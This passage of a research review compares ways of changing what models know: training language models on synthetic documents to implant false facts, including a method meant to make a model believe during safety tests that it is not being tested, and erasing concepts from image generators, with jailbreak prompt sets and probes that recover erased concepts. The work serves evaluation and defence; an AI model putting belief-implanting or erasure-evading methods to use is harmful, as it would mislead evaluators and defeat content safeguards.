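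The hidden states support a weaker conclusion. The ordinary probe classified most implanted facts as true after both prompting and document training. A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of implanted and genuine facts to find any direction that separates the false ones, still detected most of the implanted facts. It missed only document-trained facts from the most plausible grades: all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may respond to quirks of the synthetic documents, such as frequent words for surprise.

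A model is sometimes right to abandon a fact stated in its prompt. An instruction to disregard recent falsehoods and use common sense is legitimate, and following it leads to the right answer when the stated fact is false. In an ordinary update the stated fact is true, and nobody running a chatbot would tell it to distrust its own prompt. But users do contradict chatbots, and if a model told that Keir Starmer is prime minister switches back to Rishi Sunak because a user insists, the update has failed in a case that matters. The study's false facts also contradict the model's training far more than most updates would.

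None of the prompt variants that Slocum and colleagues tried narrowed the gap, though better prompts might. Pasting the whole false description into the prompt worked worst. Adding 20 example exchanges, eight of them about the false fact, worked better, but not as well as the best of the 20 prompts. Explicitly telling the model to pretend that the fact was true worked on direct questions but failed once the model had to scrutinize its reasoning. Cohen and colleagues' "Imagine that" prompt is similar, so it might also have failed if the model had been challenged. Adding the system prompt to a document-trained model gave no reliable gain and considerably weakened belief in the egregious facts.

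### What makes the documents work

Most of the facts needed fewer than 40,000 documents. The false answers usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible facts, training repeatedly on a much smaller set also worked. But for one egregious fact, repeating 2,000 documents for the same number of training steps led to the false answer 50% of the time, compared with 80% for 40,000 different documents.

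Variety in the training documents mattered most for indirect questions. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but used the fact much less in related tasks and estimates. Most fine-tuning methods for model editing train on something closer to paraphrases, or on a single sentence. This may be why Gangadhar and Stratos's fine-tuned model gave the new answer when asked for it but hardly used the new fact in free text.

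The apparent trustworthiness of a document made little difference. Even when Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, only the egregious facts became harder to implant. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training was a better predictor of success, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

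Document training has its own locality problem. Without precautions, the model began to mention the implanted fact in unrelated answers. For example, after training on a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, it might bring up the drug when asked how to choose a career in health policy. The web pages in the training mix reduced this, as did a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document, which the model saw but was not trained to predict. The marker apparently taught the model to raise the subject mainly after seeing it. The final models still mentioned the facts somewhat more often than the original model did.

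### Is the test fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit is designed for edits that replace one object with another in a single sentence. The cake temperature fits that format, but a description several paragraphs long doesn't. Slocum and colleagues turned every clause of the description into a separate claim and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite each one as a subject with an old and a new object.

This treatment worked poorly for some claims, such as the false claim that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas passed by a narrow margin. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is compact, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. A longer sentence identifies the amendment, but the edit then becomes attached to the wording of the sentence as well as to the subject. This happens because AlphaEdit uses the hidden state at the last token of the subject as the key for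 the new fact, and that state also contains information about everything earlier in the sentence.

To improve AlphaEdit's results, the researchers repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions and made several differently worded edits for each claim, in case the method only needed more data. More edits brought no consistent gain. AlphaEdit's settings may have been a poor fit, as they may have been in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

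The comparison is fair for someone who wants a model to accept a detailed account of something, and document training is the method to choose for that purpose. But the comparison is poor evidence of how well AlphaEdit changes one simple fact. The multi-part format probably doesn't fully explain AlphaEdit's results, though, because ROME's single-sentence edits also failed to carry over to related questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The study didn't test constrained fine-tuning of one layer, as in LocFT-BF, so it can't show whether document training works because of the documents or because it changes more of the model.

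### Training a model to accept whatever the prompt states

Document training needs a new run for every set of facts, whereas a prompt takes effect immediately. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine the two methods to give a model false beliefs during safety tests, such as the belief that it is not being tested.

Their method, prompt-conditioned document training, also fine-tunes on synthetic documents, but the documents cover many different facts. Each document follows a system prompt that states its fact inside a special tag, and the loss is computed only on the document. The model therefore learns in general to write as though whatever is in the tag were true. To use it, an operator puts a new fact in the tag and asks questions as usual. The training data also include true facts in the tag, and ordinary questions with an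 empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so the model learns when to ignore the tag.

The more facts the model trained on, the better this worked on facts it had never seen. Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions to Qwen3-8B, the reported rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts. An appendix gives lower rates under that definition, about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000, so the main figures probably include some responses that named the prompt.

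The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate without citing the prompt rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

On questions about causes and numerical estimates, the main model, trained on 1,025 facts, came close to models trained on documents about one fact each, except for events after the original training data. It was less likely than those models to maintain a fact when challenged. In one test, the user asks whether the fact is accurate and then twice tells the model that reliable sources contradict it. The original Qwen model with the fact in the tag still asserted it at the end of 0.6% of the conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting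 on the fact without mentioning the tag, raised the trained model's rate to 55%, but training on a single fact still did better. The reinforcement learning rewarded nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures, so Sutradhar and Roger caution that it may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the tag.

They therefore also read the hidden states, using a refined version of the logit lens. At each layer they decoded the top ten words and counted those with meanings such as "false" or "mistaken". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one. Its hidden states no longer marked false facts in the tag as false, though this isn't quite the same as believing them. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the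 trained models' count was above 0.3, so the tag seems to suppress much of the reaction to falsehood.

Using one training run for many facts did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones than training on a single false fact. The researchers asked whether various things were real or fictional and subtracted the average probability of "real" for invented names from that for real names. The original model scored 0.938, and the prompt-conditioned model, which shared one training run among many facts, scored 0.842. Models trained on a single false fact scored 0.620 on average, mainly because they assigned a higher probability of "real" to invented names.

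Results on a larger model were less encouraging. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the stated fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in at most 20% of responses. This makes the method unsuitable for a safety test that depends on the model holding a false belief, but it would matter little to an operator who only needs the model to give the new prime minister's name.

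## Can a negative prompt match concept erasure in image models?

Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. A negative prompt, which names what the image should not contain, is the obvious easy substitute. Like a fact stated in a language model's prompt, it leaves the weights unchanged. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, call it arguably the most widely used technique that works at generation time.

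### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

Most of the comparisons use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. To train such a model, developers take an image $x_0$, add random noise $\epsilon$, and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption $c$. At noise level $t$ the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for a slightly noisy image and close to 0 for one that is nearly all noise. Training minimizes the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|_2^2$.

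Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a small part of it, and the cycle repeats, often 50 times, until a clear image is left. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.)

The developers drop the caption from some training examples, so the network also learns to predict noise without a prompt. Classifier-free guidance uses this to make the image follow the prompt more closely. At every step it computes the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_p$, and the one without it, $\epsilon_\emptyset$, and exaggerates the difference:

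$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\emptyset).$$

Jain and colleagues' experiments use a default guidance scale $s$ of 7.5. If a prediction were a single number instead of thousands, and it were 0 without a prompt and 1.0 with one, the guided prediction would be $0 + 7.5 \times 1.0 = 7.5$.

### What a negative prompt changes

A negative prompt replaces the prediction without a prompt, in both places, by the prediction $\epsilon_{np}$ for the unwanted content:

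$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{np} + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_{np}).$$

If $\epsilon_{np}$ is 0.6, the result is $0.6 + 7.5 \times 0.4 = 3.6$ instead of 7.5. The two formulas differ by $-(s-1)(\epsilon_{np} - \epsilon_\emptyset)$, which here is $-6.5 \times 0.6 = -3.9$. This term doesn't contain $\epsilon_p$, so at any given step a negative prompt changes the result by the same amount whether the request is innocent or forbidden.

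The formula fails when the user asks for exactly the forbidden concept. Both predictions are then 0.6, so the guidance term is zero and the result is 0.6. Ordinary guidance would have given $7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.5$. The negative prompt therefore stops the concept from being amplified, but the model still predicts it and nothing steers the image away from it.

Writing "without" and the unwanted thing in the ordinary prompt is different from using a negative prompt, and it works badly. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that doing this on FLUX-dev, a newer model, lowered the suppression score from 14.38 to 3.88, where higher is better. This suggests that naming a thing in the prompt can make it appear in the image.

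### Safe Latent Diffusion intervenes selectively

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, refined the idea by keeping the prediction without a prompt and adding a third prediction, $\epsilon_S$, for a text that describes unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\emptyset - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\emptyset),$$

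$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

separately for each number in the prediction. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying explanation, that large values end up at 1, fits only a minimum.) Schramowski and colleagues recommend a threshold $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.03 and a scale $s_S$ between 100 and 3,000.

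In the example, the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by 0.4, which is above the threshold, so SLD leaves the guided prediction at 7.5. If the prompt's prediction were 0.59 and $s_S$ were 1,000, $\mu$ would be 1 and the result would be $7.5 \times (0.59 - 0.60) = -0.075$, almost the same as the prediction without a prompt. SLD also does not correct the first steps, to preserve the overall composition, and it strengthens its correction where successive steps push in the same direction. It has four strengths, from weak to max.

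### ESD trains the negative guidance into the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, moved the same arithmetic from generation to training. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains another to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \big(\epsilon_\emptyset - \eta\,[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\emptyset]\big)\big\|_2^2\right],$$

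where $c$ is now the name of the concept to erase, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\emptyset$ are the frozen model's predictions with and without that name, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The target is a negatively guided prediction. ESD needs no collected images, because the model under training supplies partly finished ones, and training takes 1,000 steps with one image each.

With $\epsilon_c = 0.6$ and $\eta = 1$, the target is $-0.6$. Suppose training reaches it and leaves the prediction without a prompt at 0. A user who asks for the concept gets $7.5 \times (-0.6) = -4.5$, well away from the concept, whereas a negative prompt would have left $+0.6$. The negative prompt and ESD thus use the same two directions, but ESD still works when a user asks for the concept by name.

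ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers and suppresses the concept regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity.

Later methods still use the negatively guided target. *Receler* (2023) trains small add-on modules toward it, and Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, combine it with reference images and many wordings of the concept. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) notes that negative prompts and SLD also struggled to reduce nudity beyond a certain point, and speculates that ESD has the same problem because it trains toward this target.

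### UCE solves for the new weights directly

Unified concept editing (UCE) doesn't use negative guidance. In cross-attention, two matrices turn each piece of the prompt into a key and a value, which determine where and how it affects the image. UCE recalculates these matrices so that the erased concept produces the output of a harmless substitute. Let $c_i$ be the text embeddings (numerical representations) of the concepts to erase, $v_i^*$ the old outputs for their substitutes, and $c_j$ the embeddings of concepts to preserve. The solution for either matrix is

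$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_j W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^\top + \lambda W_{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \sum_j c_j c_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is the same kind of least-squares problem that MEMIT solves to edit facts. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) presents the sum over preserved concepts as its improvement on an earlier method, TIME, which protected all directions equally. The sum also gives UCE a list of concepts to preserve, which a negative prompt lacks.

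### Artistic styles

Gandikota and colleagues included the negative prompt in their study of styles, using the artist's name as its text. They covered five modern artists and artistic topics, including the illustrator Kelly McKernan. Participants saw five real works and one other image, then rated from 1 to 5 how similar that image was to the real works. They rated images from ESD-x as less similar than those made with SLD or the negative prompt.

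Jain and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they used GPT-4o to identify the style of each image. The table shows how often GPT-4o recognized the erased style (lower is better) and its accuracy on four other styles. RECE is a version of UCE that repeats the edit to remove what the first edit left behind.

| Method | Van Gogh | Other styles | McKernan | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
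| Untouched model | 100 | 94.9 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| ESD-x | 100 | 89.2 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| UCE | 80.0 | 91.1 | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| RECE | 75.0 | 92.4 | 30.0 | 68.8 |
| Negative prompt | 47.4 | 82.7 | 25.0 | 65.4 |

The negative prompt removed both styles most often, but with Van Gogh it also disturbed other painters' styles more than any weight-changing method did. The samples are probably tiny, since several percentages match fractions such as 9 of 19 and 13 of 16. ESD-x's apparent strengthening of McKernan's style may therefore be a difference of only one or two images.

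The measures also differ. GPT-4o may still name Van Gogh when only traces of his style remain, whereas a similarity rating can fall gradually. But ESD also did worst in a small human study by Jain and colleagues, with 23 people and eight prompts. Participants picked the image that looked least like a Van Gogh while still following the prompt. They chose SLD's image 36% of the time, ESD's 18%, and the one from a corrected negative prompt the rest of the time. There is no good evidence that changing the weights works better for styles.

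### Objects and faces

The results for objects are much clearer. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) erased ten easily recognized kinds of object one at a time, asked for "a photo of" each, and had an image classifier label 500 results. Jain and colleagues ran a similar test and also measured how often the classifier recognized the nine objects that were not meant to be erased. The table gives averages in percent.

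| Method | Erased object, Pham and colleagues | Erased object, Jain and colleagues | Other objects, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 77.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ESD | 0.2 | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 2.6 | 79.8 |
| SLD, medium strength | 23.0 | – | – |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 19.4 | 56.9 |

The guidance term vanishes when the prompt and negative prompt are identical, and "a photo of a golf ball" with the negative prompt "golf ball" comes close to this. In both experiments, the classifier still detected a golf ball in about 45% of these images. ESD and UCE change what the model generates from a concept's name, so direct requests are the easiest case for them.

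The negative prompt lowered accuracy on the other nine objects by 21 points, presumably because it steers images away from the erased concept whatever the user requests. An operator could reduce this loss by applying the negative prompt only when a filter detects the concept. UCE lost no accuracy on these objects, but its list of concepts to preserve may well have included them, which would be similar to training on the benchmark's retain set. ESD, which has no such list, lost 15 points.

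The baseline's results for a single object can vary widely between studies. With a negative prompt, the classifier recognized a French horn in 62.4% of the images in Pham and colleagues' test but in none of the images in Jain and colleagues' test. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so differences in the wording or other settings must explain the gap.

The negative prompt performed worst on faces. When Pham and colleagues tried to erase Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, a celebrity detector still recognized them in 44.7% of images made with the negative prompt, compared with 5.0% for SLD, 0.4% for ESD and none for UCE. Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods they tested are effective when the prompt names the concept, but this overstates how well the negative prompt worked.

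### Nudity

Gandikota and colleagues tested the erasure of nudity on I2P, a set of 4,703 real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected because they tend to produce inappropriate images. Many of the prompts sound harmless. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on filtered data, still produced 417. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues describe its results as on par with SLD and such retraining. On a poster with the same title, Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD erases more nudity than either, but neither claim covers the plain negative prompt.

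Jain and colleagues make that comparison. Their negative prompt lists eight words and phrases, such as "naked" and "topless". The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced an image with detected nudity, first for I2P and then for four sets of jailbreak prompts. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of images made from 10,000 everyday captions with those of real photographs. Lower is better in every column.

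| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnLearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 17.8 | 87.4 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.7 |
| ESD | 2.87 | 29.5 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| UCE | 0.87 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.8 |
| SLD, maximum strength | 1.74 | 32.6 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 28.4 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 18.3 |

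On the users' prompts, the negative prompt did better than ESD and about as well as UCE. If Jain and colleagues used all 4,703 prompts, the gap between 0.74% and 0.87% is about six images. The negative prompt also had nearly the same effect on ordinary images as ESD and UCE, measured by FID and a score for how well images match their captions. The negative prompt listed eight terms, which may have given it an advantage over a method that erases a single word.

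This success is compatible with the failure on objects. Most I2P prompts only hint at nudity, so the two predictions stay far enough apart for the guidance to work. FID over everyday captions is also a weak measure of damage to related content the operator wants to keep, which is the kind of damage seen in the object test.

The results on the jailbreak sets are mixed. On the 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts in the table, the negative prompt and ESD differ by a single image, but on the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, the negative prompt failed more than three times as often as ESD. The P4D prompts were designed to defeat ESD and SLD, yet ESD still did better on them than the negative prompt. AdvUnlearn, which builds on ESD by including attacks in training, blocked every jailbreak prompt. Its images match their captions somewhat less well, scoring 0.286, compared with 0.301 for the negative prompt and 0.304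 for the original model.

The negative prompt did little to prevent violent images. On 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts, a detector flagged 94.8% of the images generated with it, compared with 99.6% for the original model, 89.8% for UCE and 86.0% for ESD. Jain and colleagues treat these figures as only indicative because violence is hard to define and the detector is noisy.

### Correcting the negative prompt

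Jain and colleagues trace the failures to the vanishing guidance term, which they call guidance collapse. Let $\delta = \|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_{np}\|_2$ be the gap between the two predictions. Under the standard formula, the guided prediction is $s\delta$ away from the prediction for the forbidden concept, so the two stay close when the gap is small. A jailbreak prompt can cause this without naming the concept if it makes the network predict what it would predict for the concept. They measured a gap below 1.0 at 39% of steps for Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 10% for harmless ones.

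Raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the failure rate on the Ring-A-Bell set from 28.4% to 49.5%, because it also amplified whatever remained of the attacker's prompt. FID worsened from 18.3 to 25.3.

Their first correction goes back to the prediction without a prompt as the starting point:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_{np}).$$

In the running example, this formula gives 3.0 instead of 3.6, which is a small change. But when the prompt and the negative prompt are the same, it gives 0 instead of 0.6, so the model generates an image as if it had no prompt. Earlier researchers had used the same formula to combine several prompts. The formula requires a third prediction at each step.

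The second correction adjusts the unfinished image itself. Before each step, the program moves $x_t$ a little in the direction that lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which makes the gap smaller still. That seems perverse, but with the new starting point a gap of zero is safe, so the adjustment deliberately brings about the collapse when a prompt is already close to the forbidden concept. The exponential factor keeps it from affecting other prompts much. With $\sigma = 1$, the setting for nudity, the factor is 0.61 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 3.

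Jain and colleagues call the combination TraSCE. The table shows what each part contributes on the same Ring-A-Bell set and gives the time per image where they report it.

| Version | Nudity detected (%) | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard negative prompt | 28.4 | 18.3 | 5.45 |
| With the adjustment only | 10.6 | 18.5 | – |
| With the new starting point only | 10.5 | 18.6 | 6.80 |
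| With both | 2.1 | 17.4 | 14.29 |

Changing only the starting point makes the negative prompt match UCE (9.5%) and takes a quarter more computing time. This is the most useful result for anyone choosing a baseline, because the method is still a negative prompt with one term of the formula changed. The full version is harder to call simple, since it computes a gradient through the network at every step, takes 2.6 times as long, and has two settings that Jain and colleagues chose separately for each kind of content.

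The full version beats UCE on every nudity set and ESD on all but MMA-Diffusion, where it fails on 16.6% of prompts and ESD fails on 12.7%. It does worse than AdvUnlearn. On violence, it lowers the failure rate from 94.8% to 50.0%. Some of its successes on jailbreak prompts are incoherent pictures, though many of those prompts are strings of near-random words with no correct picture.

For objects, the correction nearly eliminates the erased object but still harms the others. The classifier recognized the erased object in only 0.06% of images, down from 19.4%, and golf balls disappeared completely. The prompts were plain requests for the object, so the collapse also explains failures that involve no attacker. But accuracy on the other nine objects was 55.8%, slightly below the standard negative prompt's 56.9%, as the formula predicts. Compared with ordinary guidance, the corrected version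 shifts every prediction by $-s(\epsilon_{np} - \epsilon_\emptyset)$. This shift is slightly stronger than the standard negative prompt's, and it still applies regardless of what the user asked for.

### Newer models and longer lists

Jain and colleagues also applied TraSCE to FLUX.1-dev, which has a different architecture from Stable Diffusion. On I2P, a detector with a stricter threshold flagged 605 images from the original model, 506 after ESD, 173 after UCE and 10 with TraSCE. UCE raised FID from 20.4 to 30.7, while TraSCE raised it to 21.4. A corrected negative prompt seems to transfer well to FLUX, unlike weight-changing methods designed for Stable Diffusion. The comparison omits the standard negative prompt, so it can't show how much of TraSCE's advantage comes from the correction.

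Other recent papers often omit a negative-prompt baseline too. In *Concept Corrector* (2025), Meng, Peng and colleagues compare their method with nine others, including SLD at maximum strength, but not with a plain negative prompt. They argue that text-based methods miss prompts such as "A woman looking seductive", which imply nudity without mentioning it. Their method instead checks the half-finished image for the concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE among its baselines, partly because UCE works with any architecture that has the right kind of attention layers.

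Weight editing probably has an advantage over negative prompts when the list of forbidden concepts is long. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), one method related to UCE removes up to 100 concepts and another makes more than 1,000 changes at once. With a negative prompt, the operator has to put all the concepts into one text, which gives the model a single prediction to steer away from. Jain and colleagues show that this works for two concepts, and only with example images.

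## Do image models lose an erased concept or avoid it?

A negative prompt can't remove a concept from the model, because anyone who leaves the prompt out gets the original model. ESD and UCE take more work, since they change the weights and someone then has to check what else has changed. Jain and colleagues' corrected negative prompt suppressed objects better than either method, although UCE preserved other objects better. The main remaining reason to change the weights is the hope that the model loses the concept. If it only learns to avoid the concept, the change acts like a negative prompt that users can't leave out. In 2023, Pham and colleagues found that erased concepts could still be recovered after each of the seven erasure methods they tested, which included the negative prompt as well as methods that change the weights.

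### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things an edit might do. In guidance-based avoidance, it changes how the prompt steers generation, so the word "church" steers the model toward something else, though the model could still draw a church. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of churches improbable whatever the prompt. The word still steers the model toward churches, but the model generates the nearest thing it can draw.

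Ordinary outputs can't show whether a model has lost a concept or is avoiding it. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string, so a model that responds to "church" with a coherent picture of something else may have lost the concept or may be avoiding it. Saying that a concept was destroyed is also a weaker claim than saying it was removed from the weights, because destruction concerns only what the model is likely to generate. Lee and colleagues showed that a language model can keep knowledge in its weights even when its outputs match those of a model without that knowledge.

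The study tested seven methods for erasing ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For gradient ascent, it used 500 images of the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them.

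The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognized the erased object. The last column gives its accuracy on the other concepts.

| Method | Plain prompt | Search from example images | Prompt search | Completing an unfinished image | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
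| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues classify UCE and both versions of ESD as methods that make the model avoid the concept, which fits ESD's use of negative guidance as a training target. Gradient ascent is their clearest example of a method that destroys the concept. Task Vector and STEREO mostly resemble gradient ascent. RECE withstood the prompt search fairly well but otherwise behaved much like UCE.

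### What each probe can establish

The first two probes search automatically for an input that brings the concept back. A successful search proves that the edited model can generate the concept from some input, but not that the model held the knowledge before the search, especially when the search starts from example images, which show what the concept looks like. A failed search may mean only that the search was too weak.

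Two other probes provide visual context. In one, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps and the edited model finishes the image. With 10 steps, the setting shown in the table, UCE completed a recognizable object 62% of the time, compared with 78% for the original model. UCE apparently doesn't steer away from an object that has already begun to form. But the unfinished image contains information from the original model, so even a model that had never seen a church might finish a half-formed one. General damage to the model could also cause a low score. Gradient ascent does worse on other concepts too, but it still gets 52% of them right, so damage alone doesn't explain its 3% score.

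In the other visual probe, the edited model fills in a blank square at the center of a picture of the concept. Classifier accuracy means little here, because about 80% of the picture is untouched. It is better to score only the filled square with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. ESD-u restored less than gradient ascent, which contradicts the classification. Task Vector, which withstood the input searches, still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

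The noise probe uses the original prompt and adds extra randomness at each step, so that generation can reach regions it would otherwise miss. It supplies no example images, so a success is good evidence that the model still has the concept. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers made 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If every image independently had ESD-x's ordinary 3.6% chance of showing the object, a set of 24 would include at least one success 59% of the time, so the extra noise may contribute less than the repeated attempts.

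Finally, Lu and colleagues traced what the model draws in place of the erased concept as the edit gets stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images gradually shifted to a consistent substitute, whereas ESD produced varied images like those from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. UCE could do this by design, because its substitutes are chosen.

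In the published version, Lu and colleagues replaced the input searches with a small classifier that recognizes the concept in unfinished images and pushes generation toward it. This revealed traces in models that had withstood other probes, although the classifier also adds its own information about the concept. They conclude that most existing methods make models avoid concepts without eliminating them. The evidence for this is strong for UCE and ESD, because the concepts returned with the original prompt. The evidence that the other methods destroy a concept is mostly that tests failed to find it.

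### Can an edited model still start from ordinary noise?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* using inversion, which runs the generation process backward, from an existing image to starting noise that would produce it. They hypothesized that a model that has lost a concept should have no likely starting noise that leads to a good image of it.

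In Stable Diffusion, the starting noise $z$ consists of $k = 16{,}384$ numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its negative log-likelihood is

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2.$$

For a random draw this is about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. If only noise with a value far outside that range could produce a church image, a random draw would practically never produce one.

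Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted images of the erased concept and a reference set of everyday photographs. They measured how far each group's values were from those of random noise, then divided the erased concept's distance by the photographs' distance. A ratio near 1 means that the erased concept's images start from noise about as ordinary as the photographs do, while a high ratio suggests forgetting. In their illustration of thorough erasure, the ratio is 43.

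The table gives the range over the edited models available for each concept, from nine methods in all.

| Concept | Edited models | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
| Church | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |

The edited models also reconstructed the images about as accurately as the untouched model did. By this test, erasure had changed almost nothing. However, the ratio can hide general damage. After one method, EraseDiff, the noise for nude images was more than five times as far from normal as in the untouched model. The noise for everyday photographs was almost 14 times as far, so the ratio fell to 0.54.

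The researchers also found at least ten clearly different starting points for the same erased image, and suggested that full erasure may therefore be intractable. But these starting points are "likely" only in the sense that they look like ordinary random noise. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses with about 500 heads looks ordinary too, yet the chance of tossing that exact sequence is tiny. Similarly, finding ordinary-looking noise that leads to a church doesn't show how often random noise would do so. The result is evidence of what the model can represent, but it is little guide to what a user will come across.

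The study also lacks a comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept. Inversion is powerful enough that such a model might reconstruct a parachute from what it learned about sky and cloth. The researchers did try inversion on a church image cut into small squares and shuffled, which no model would have learned to draw. The reconstruction was poor, and its starting noise had a value of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above a typical draw. The test therefore has some power to detect unfamiliar images, but a shuffled church is much stranger than an object missing from the training data. *M-ErasureBench* (2026) also used inversion and reports that, with full access to the model, erased concepts reappeared more than half the time in nearly all categories.

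### Restoring the missing signal

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activations using sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a small number of active features. They compared paired prompts, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog, and found features that responded to the cat in the original model but responded more weakly after erasure. They then added the original model's values for a few dozen of these features to the edited model while it generated images of new scenes.

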